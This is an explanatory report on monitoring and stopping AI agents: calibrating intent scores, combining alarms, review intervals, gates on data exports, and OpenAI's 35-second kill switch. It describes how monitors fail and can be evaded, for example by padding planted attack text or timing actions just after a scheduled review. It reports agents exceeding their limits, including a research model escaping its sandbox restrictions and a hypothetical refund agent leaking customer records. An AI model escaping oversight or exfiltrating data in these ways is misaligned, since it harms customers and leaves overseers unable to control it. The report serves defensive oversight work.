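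The response to one event can depend on earlier ones. Under the rules in *SafetyDrift*, for example, an agent that has read sensitive data moves up a risk level when it runs code. A company could let an agent run code freely until it reads customer data, then require a review.

First-use flags need a record of what is normal. Everything is new on an agent's first day, so the company has to collect some ordinary runs before the flags are useful. It also has to check what those runs contain. A record built in June from the behaviour of OpenAI's agents would have included writing files to the package server as normal, because the agents had been doing it since April.

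The record should also be specific to the task. The finance agents may use a payment credential every day, but the refund agent has no reason to use it. A flag that fires only when a credential is new to the whole company would miss the login at step 5. Yu and colleagues don't report separate error rates for their first-use flags, so a company would have to measure how often its own flags interrupt harmless work.

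### Turning an intent score into a probability

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. When a language model judges intent, its scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the actions it scores at 0.9 are harmful. A model can rank actions well without being calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that an action has a 90% chance of being harmful.

Even a calibrated score can be wrong when the share of harmful actions changes. Suppose a company calibrates the model on a test set in which half the actions are harmful. A score of 0.9 means the odds that an action is harmful are 9 to 1. In ordinary use, where 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, those odds fall to 9 to 9,999, so an action with the same score has about a 0.09% probability of being harmful.

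That is still high enough to hold an export with a possible loss of $20,000, which the company should hold at any score above about 0.5. It should hold the file edit, which costs $50 to fix, only at scores above about 0.9975. This assumes that exports and edits are equally likely to be harmful, which the company should check. A single cut-off would be far too strict for the edits or far too loose for the exports.

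*SafetyDrift* uses test results, rather than the cost rule, to recommend a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5 for the predicted chance of a violation. In that range, its monitor caught over 90% of violations and flagged fewer than 15% of harmless runs. Under the cost rule, these thresholds make sense only if a needless hold is at least two-thirds as bad as a violation. They might be reasonable if many of the violations are harmless emails, but they would be much too high for leaks of customer records. The test included only 34 harmless runs, so the false-positive rate is uncertain.

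The paper suggests adjusting the threshold to the setting, with a lower one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant. A company can do this by entering its own costs in the formula.

A score can also measure something other than intent. Raghav's probe caught 82% of the calls in which an agent revealed the secret, but it also flagged disclosures the agent was permitted to make. It had apparently learned to detect upcoming disclosures more than rule violations. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because permitted and forbidden disclosures may receive the same score. The software needs a separate record of what the agent is allowed to disclose.

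### When the signals disagree

The simplest way to combine signals of pace, scope and intent is to hold the action if any of them fires, but each added signal makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent signals each give a false alarm in 5% of harmless sessions, about 40% of those sessions will have at least one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same problem in screening for criminals, where checking more attributes causes more innocent people to match a suspicious profile by chance.

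Requiring every signal to fire, by contrast, can let suspicious actions through. In the refund leak, the agent's pace is normal when it logs in to the second system at step 5, so this rule would allow the login no matter how suspicious the credential is.

Adding up the evidence works better, provided the signals are independent. Suppose again that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. A flag from the automated reviewer raises the probability that an action is dangerous to about 2%. Suppose a second flag, for using another account's credential, appears in 40% of dangerous actions and 0.2% of harmless ones. If the flags are independent, the two together raise the probability to about 81%.

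But the two flags may respond to the same thing. If every harmless action that triggers the credential flag also triggers the reviewer, the probability with both flags is only about 1.6%. The second flag then adds no evidence, and it would be a mistake to treat the pair as strong evidence. The company should count how often the flags occur together in harmless runs.

Averaging the signals can hide a useful one. On a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, one of Dubey's monitors had an AUROC of 0.779, while another did no better than chance. Equal-weight averages that included the second monitor scored 0.438 to 0.463. Dubey's main monitor instead uses the highest of its running sums, so a change in one measurement can trigger the alarm by itself.

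Combining signals is most useful when they miss different problems. In Dubey's tests, a language model judging the runs caught all 21 cases where the agent's goal had drifted, but only 18% of the cases where a tool had returned corrupted data. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases in the same comparison.

Two signals can also contradict each other. For example, the intent model may score the login at step 5 as reasonable because the manager wanted a thorough summary, while the login record shows that the credential belongs to the payments team. The record should take priority because it comes from a system the agent can't edit. In the database migration, the owner's written order should clear an alarm caused by high pace and bulk copying, but an explanation from the agent shouldn't.

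### Recording, replaying and planting

A company can test a threshold by running the monitor for a few weeks without letting it block anything. Staff can then review the logged actions it would have blocked and check whether they were harmless. If it would have blocked 40 of 10,000 harmless actions, the true false-positive rate is probably between 0.29% and 0.54%. Fixed limits should stay on during the trial, because the monitor won't stop a leak. The trial can't show how the agent would respond to a block.

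Recording alone gives little information about missed attacks. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the company would need to record about 520,000 actions to collect 52 dangerous ones, the number in Anthropic's test. Staff would also have to recognise all 52.

Past incidents provide some of the missing cases. The company can replay their logs to check at which step the monitor would have raised the alarm, and whether someone could still have stopped the agent. It should set aside a few incidents for testing, since a threshold tuned to catch a particular intrusion will also catch it in the replay.

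The company can estimate the monitor's catch rate by planting test cases. If the monitor catches 83 of 100 planted actions, its true catch rate on such cases is probably between 74% and 89%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them, the company would need about 60 planted cases with no misses.

The planted cases have to resemble ordinary work, or the monitor may react to an irrelevant difference. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a set of conversations, every gradual attack had three user turns and every direct attack had one, so a program could have told them apart perfectly just by counting turns. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar flaw in AgentDojo, where searching for five fixed attack phrases separated attacked runs from harmless ones almost perfectly. Staff who plant test cases should vary the wording and match the length and tools of real tasks.

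They should also test signals that an attacker can influence. Abbasi and colleagues found that their simple detector had learned to associate short tool results with attacks. When they added 1,200 characters to the planted text that the agents read, the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't test whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agents.

### Setting an alert budget

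Every flag sent to a person takes time, so a company needs an alert budget, meaning the number of flags its staff can review properly. Two hours of review a day at five minutes per flag allows 24 flags. If the agents take 10,000 reviewed actions a day, the reviewer from the earlier example would produce 41 flags.

The company could raise the threshold until only 24 flags a day remain, but it would miss more dangerous actions. Reviewing a flag costs $5 at $60 an hour. Each review has an average 2% chance of preventing a $20,000 loss, so it is worth about $400, even before the company ranks the flags by risk. Paying for another hour and a half of review is therefore much cheaper than ignoring 17 flags a day. If the staff aren't available, the agents should do less of the work that causes the flags.

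An alert budget is a poor target on its own. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from a new kind of work, so that the detectors would raise as many alerts as before. This reduced the simple detector's false alarms, but a different detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, even though the number of alerts looked normal. Holding alerts at 24 a day could also hide a real increase in attacks, so a company should continue planting test cases after it sets the threshold.

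### After a change of model or task

A threshold that works for one model may fail for another. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents using the open model Qwen 2.5, then applied it to agents doing the same tasks with Llama 3.1. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. After recalibration on healthy Llama 3.1 runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885.

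New tools cause a similar problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of every tool their simple detector had learned, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they hadn't trained on either of their benchmarks, flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on one and 31.3% on the other. They recommend checking a monitor's threshold on local traffic before trusting its alerts.

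A company should repeat the recording period when it changes the model, adds tools or gives the agent a new kind of task. For a small change, replaying old incidents and a sample of recent harmless runs may be enough. Until the new threshold is ready, the agent can work with narrower permissions.

When an alert is often wrong, staff usually add an exclusion so that the rule ignores the activity that caused it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist. Suppose the company stops alerts about files sent to its auditor, then changes auditors a year later. Unless somebody removes the exclusion, an agent could still send customer records to the old firm without raising an alert. Giving each exclusion an owner and an expiry date would prevent that.

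## How often to review without losing the speed

A company uses thresholds to decide which single actions to hold, but it also has to decide how much of an agent's other work to review, and how often. Too many reviews cancel the time the agent saves, and too few let a problem continue for hours.

### How many agents one person can cover

Suppose an agent makes a tool call every 5 seconds, or 720 an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work then takes six hours. If the agent also waits for each answer, a task of 720 calls takes seven hours instead of one.

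An automated reviewer is faster. In Wu and colleagues' tests of Caper, which gives a reviewer a report of what each command changed, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, and 95% took no more than 6.4 seconds. Without the report, the median was about the same, but the slowest 5% took at least 11.4 seconds, so the report did not slow approvals overall.

Even 3.2 seconds per review adds up if the reviewer checks every call. Most products avoid this delay by reviewing few calls. In OpenAI's example from internal use, only 7.2% of actions went to the reviewer.

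| Who checks the calls | Calls per hour |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 720 |
| An automated reviewer, on 7.2% of calls | About 690 |
| An automated reviewer, on every call | About 440 |
| A person, on every call | About 100 |

These figures assume that the reviewer is always free and that each check takes the typical time.

A person who reviews 1% of the calls spends 3.6 minutes on each hour of an agent's work, so one person can cover about 16 agents. But if those calls are chosen at random, there is only about a 6% chance that they include any of the six dangerous actions in the refund leak (steps 3 to 8). Reviewers would use the same 3.6 minutes better on calls that software has picked for their risk.

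Sixteen agents also leave the reviewer almost no free time. If the agents have to wait for an answer and their requests arrive at random, a request waits about a minute on average before the reviewer gets to it, compared with about 17 seconds with eight agents. A company that wants quick answers needs reviewers with some free time.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes two ways to measure this load. One counts human interventions on completed tasks. The other, TCR@k, is the share of tasks completed with at most *k* interventions each. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It finishes six without help, two after one approval each and one after five approvals, and fails the last. Its load is seven interventions, TCR@0 is 60% and TCR@1 is 80%.

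Both measures assume that the person approves every request, so they measure how much reviewing an agent causes but not how good the reviewing is. The first also leaves out failed tasks, during which agents in the paper's tests repeatedly attempted actions that broke the policy. A real reviewer would have to deal with those requests too, at least until somebody stopped the run.

### An interval for periodic review

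A person can review the whole run at regular intervals instead of judging individual calls. The best interval depends on how much time and effort a review takes and how fast damage grows when something is wrong.

Let *c* be the cost of one review, λ the rate at which the agent goes wrong, and *h* the damage per hour until somebody stops it. If a review takes place every *T* hours, reviewing costs *c*/*T* per hour. A problem is equally likely to start at any moment between two reviews, so on average it runs for *T*/2 hours before the next one. The total cost per hour is

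$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

A longer interval makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest where the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*h*/2, equals zero, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

Suppose a review costs $5, the agent goes wrong once in 1,000 hours, and a problem costs $10,000 an hour. The best interval is then one hour.

| Interval | Cost of reviews per hour | Expected damage per hour | Total |
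|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $20.00 | $1.25 | $21.25 |
| 30 minutes | $10.00 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 1 hour | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 hours | $2.50 | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| 8 hours | $0.63 | $40.00 | $40.63 |

By comparison, a person paid $60 an hour who reviewed every call would cost $360 for each hour of the agent's work.

Nobody knows λ or *h* precisely, but the interval doesn't have to be exact. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only 25%. Because of the square root, a company that underestimates λ by a factor of four chooses an interval only twice as long as it should. John W. Young worked out the same kind of formula in 1974 for how often a long computation should save its progress, and engineers have long used it.

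The cost *c* should include only the part of a review's cost that doesn't depend on its length, such as the time the reviewer needs to recall the task and open the log. Reading 720 calls takes the same time in one sitting or two, so reading time adds to the bill but doesn't affect the interval. Five minutes of review, or $5 at $60 an hour, is enough for an hour of the agent's work only if software condenses the log first.

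The interval can also change during a run. When an agent keeps failing at its task or has just read customer data, it may be more likely to go wrong. If that raises λ a hundredfold, to once in ten hours, the best interval falls from one hour to six minutes.

A fixed review schedule is easy to avoid. A manager who wants to steal records could start the export just after the hourly review. Reviews at random times prevent this, but if they are completely random and still average one an hour, the average wait for the next review doubles from 30 minutes to an hour.

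### When reviews miss the problem

The formula so far assumes that the reviewer notices every problem. If each review catches it with probability *q*, the reviewer needs 1/*q* reviews on average. The first comes *T*/2 hours after the problem starts and the others follow at intervals of *T*, so the mean delay is

$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

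With hourly reviews that catch half the problems, the mean delay before a problem is caught is 1.5 hours. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, the rate for single commands in Anthropic's experiment, the mean delay is almost seven hours.

Weaker reviews therefore need shorter intervals. With the same costs as before, the best interval is about 35 minutes when *q* is 50% and about 16 minutes when it is 13.6%. But shorter intervals don't fully make up for weak reviews. When *q* is 13.6%, the total cost is about $37 an hour instead of $10, so the company could spend a good deal on better reviews and still save money.

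More frequent reviews may also lower *q*, because people tire and start to expect that nothing is wrong. If a company switches from hourly to half-hourly reviews and the catch rate drops from 50% to 25%, the mean delay rises from 1.5 to 1.75 hours, and the company pays for twice as many reviews. No experiment appears to have measured how quickly *q* falls with the number of whole-run reviews, so a company would have to plant test cases at different review intervals to find out.

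The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which is as doubtful here as it is for single actions. A reviewer who accepts the agent's explanation at one review will probably accept it again at the next.

### Why a leak needs a gate

Periodic review works when damage builds up over time and somebody can stop it, such as when an agent keeps sending customers wrong refund amounts. It doesn't work for exfiltration, because the whole loss happens when the data leaves. If *L* is that loss, the cost per hour becomes

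$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \lambda L$$

The interval no longer affects the damage, so the total keeps falling as *T* grows. Under the formula, the company would stop reviewing altogether. That conclusion is correct for reviews after the leak, which can't bring the data back, although they may still help the company warn its customers.

A review can prevent the leak only if it comes after the run has gone wrong and before the data leaves. At one call every 5 seconds, the refund agent goes from step 3 to step 8 in 25 seconds. An hourly review has a 0.7% chance of falling in that window. Even if copying the records takes another ten minutes, the chance rises to only about 17%, and the reviewer still has to notice what is happening.

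The export therefore needs a gate, no matter how often someone reviews the rest of the run. The gate adds little delay because exports are rare. In the refund example, it would stop the agent once, at step 8.

### What users of Claude Code do

People who use agents every day have moved in roughly this direction, approving fewer actions and intervening more while the agent works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and agents other companies had built on its models.

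According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without approving any of its actions about 20% of the time. Users with 750 or more sessions did so over 40% of the time.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, reports that they interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. Anthropic's explanation is that new users tend to approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when needed.

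That explanation fits both trends, but the data doesn't show that the newer habit is safer. People interrupt for many reasons, including to give the agent information it lacks. Users who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten, so experience may not explain their behaviour.

The agent also stops itself. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude stopped for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic makes this comparison for the most complex tasks. These stops take no reviewing time until they happen, but they are often about the work rather than its risks. For example, jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the study, lists offering the user a choice between approaches as one reason for stopping. An agent that doesn't realise it has gone beyond its task has no reason to stop and ask.

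The study also found that 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the agent making 720 calls an hour, a gate on those actions would stop it about six times an hour and take three minutes of a person's time. A five-minute review every hour would bring the total to about eight minutes, so one person could cover seven agents.

This estimate depends on a figure with several weaknesses. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, and for privacy reasons nobody checked the calls by hand. The sample contained single calls rather than whole sessions, so an ordinary-looking read that later led to a leak could count as reversible. An agent that emails customers all day will have a much higher share of irreversible calls than one that edits code. The gate also has to recognise these calls before they run, which is harder than labelling them afterwards.

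### Gains in output and the work they create

Anthropic's best evidence for the value of fewer interruptions is that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison. If it compared users with non-users, the people who chose auto mode may already have been the heaviest users, which could explain some of the difference. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality.

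Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That makes the tool feel very different to use, but any product that asks fewer questions will run longer between interruptions, whether or not people finish more work. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests the next morning.

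If a team spends 20 hours a week reviewing code, 25% more pull requests of the same size add five hours. If the team can't spare those hours, the changes wait in a queue or reviewers read them less carefully. Removing approval prompts can therefore move the bottleneck from the start of the work to the end.

Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, still keep some checks partway through the agent's work, for actions that reach other people. At Nuro, an engineer approves each of the agent's comments on a colleague's code before it goes out, and Garner's platform manager has set auto mode not to approve messages or emails.

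Figures from Cursor, another coding tool with an automated reviewer, suggest that such a system rarely needs a person. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats that use it have at least one interruption. As in auto mode, the agent can often find another way to proceed after a block. Cursor published these figures itself, and they measure how convenient the feature is, not how many dangerous actions it misses.

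### What oversight costs

Human oversight can cost more than the tokens an agent uses. In The Business Times, Pan cites a McKinsey analysis of a bank's customer-service agent, in which oversight made up 70% to 75% of variable running costs and tokens 20% to 25%. Halving the cost of oversight would therefore save about three times as much as halving the cost of tokens.

This is one agent, and Pan works for a company that sells database software to banks. He doesn't say in his letter how much of the agent's work people reviewed, or what losses they prevented. Oversight's share of costs also can't show that oversight is excessive, because the share would rise if tokens became cheaper, even if nobody reviewed more.

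Automated monitors cost much less, although the figures vary. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its riskiest research adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If an agent used $10 of computing an hour, monitoring would add $2, compared with $3.60 for a person to review 1% of its calls.

A two-stage design like auto mode's can reduce this further. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used one to cut the overhead of its constitutional classifiers, which check a model's text for forbidden content, from 23% to about 1%. Checking text is a narrower job than judging a long run, so an agent monitor may not reach 1%. Anthropic says only that auto mode's reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens per call. It has stopped charging most subscribers for them.

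These percentages leave out some of the work, expense and delay. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had required substantial engineering and brought great cost and delays to its research.

### Detecting a problem and stopping it

After a monitor raises an alarm, the exposure window stays open until a person or program decides what to do and the decision takes effect. An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how long this can take.

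NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and used it to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was then supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

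In November, OpenAI announced a system meant to stop models reliably. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how a monitor can stop a researcher's job. The job first gets an ID from Control Room. Whenever it needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly stores recent permissions instead of asking about every request. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

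Because the stop happens in the engine, it doesn't depend on the research job obeying an instruction to shut down. Control Room also fails closed, so if it breaks down, no research job gets any output. That protects against an agent that disables the system, but one fault could halt all the research.

For the agent that acts every 5 seconds, the difference between these delays is large.

| Delay | Length | Further calls |
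|---|---|---|
| From a stop order to the end of output in Control Room | Up to 35 seconds | 7 |
| Average wait for an hourly review that catches everything | 30 minutes | 360 |
| Average wait for hourly reviews that catch half | 1.5 hours | 1,080 |
| From the September alert to the shutdown | About 2.5 hours | 1,800 |

Seven calls can still be too many. If a monitor ordered a stop when the refund agent searched for credentials at step 4, the agent could send the archive 20 seconds later, before the order took effect. So a fast stop doesn't replace the gate at step 8.

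Control Room also shortens only the last part of the delay. In the September incident, the monitor had already found the problem, but there was confusion over whether the run should have stopped. That confusion could cause the same delay again if a person has to give the order. OpenAI could avoid this by letting certain alerts stop a run automatically, though some of those stops would be false alarms.

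CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published neither independent tests of the system nor figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistaken. CIOL also points out that the research process may keep running after the model's output ends. If the agent has already started a script that uploads an archive, for instance, refusing further output won't stop the upload. Someone also has to end the script, cut the network connection or block the account it uses.

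Cancelling a credential may not take effect immediately either. Many systems accept an access token until it expires, so a one-hour token could still work for up to an hour after Control Room has stopped the model.

### The US agencies' guidance

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary advice on these problems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

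The guidance treats detecting and stopping as separate practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an operator should have a shutdown policy that covers unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that break down or are tampered with. Covering monitors matters for periodic review because a missed review otherwise looks the same as an uneventful one.

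Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that operators should cut off the affected agent automatically, disable any passwords and keys it may have used, and pause similar runs if the incident is serious. In the July attack on Hugging Face, pausing similar runs after the June alert might have stopped the other agents in time.

The agencies don't set a time limit for stopping an agent or an interval for reviews. A company can choose both to match its risks, but it could also follow the guidance and still take two and a half hours to stop an agent.

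The advice covers only some of the causes of a leak. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take, and that they count an attacker's planted text as an instruction. A leak by the refund agent would therefore be a control incident if it resulted from misplaced helpfulness, but not if the agent was following instructions in an attachment. The distinction may be useful for reporting, but it makes no difference to stopping the agent, because the agent sends the archive just as quickly in both cases.

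In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga makes the more serious criticism that the guidance leaves out organisations that other people's agents break into. The article says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Mitiga sells services to such organisations, but the delays support the argument, because being able to stop an agent in 35 seconds is little help if detection takes 72 days.

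Participants in a NIST workshop in May had warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several connected services. The participants saw a need for ways to contain an agent by its permissions, which would mean withdrawing its access everywhere at once. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes advice that CISA issued in December for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing AI-driven attacks.

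The agencies' October suggestions include canaries, planted items that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits. These could shorten the time it takes both to detect a problem and to stop the agent. A company could put a fake credential in the configuration files that the refund agent searches at step 4. No legitimate task needs that credential, so if the agent tries to log in with it at step 5, software can stop the run without waiting for a person to decide. The login fails anyway, so the agent can't use it to reach the second system during the 35 seconds. If the agent picks a real credential instead, the canary won't detect it.
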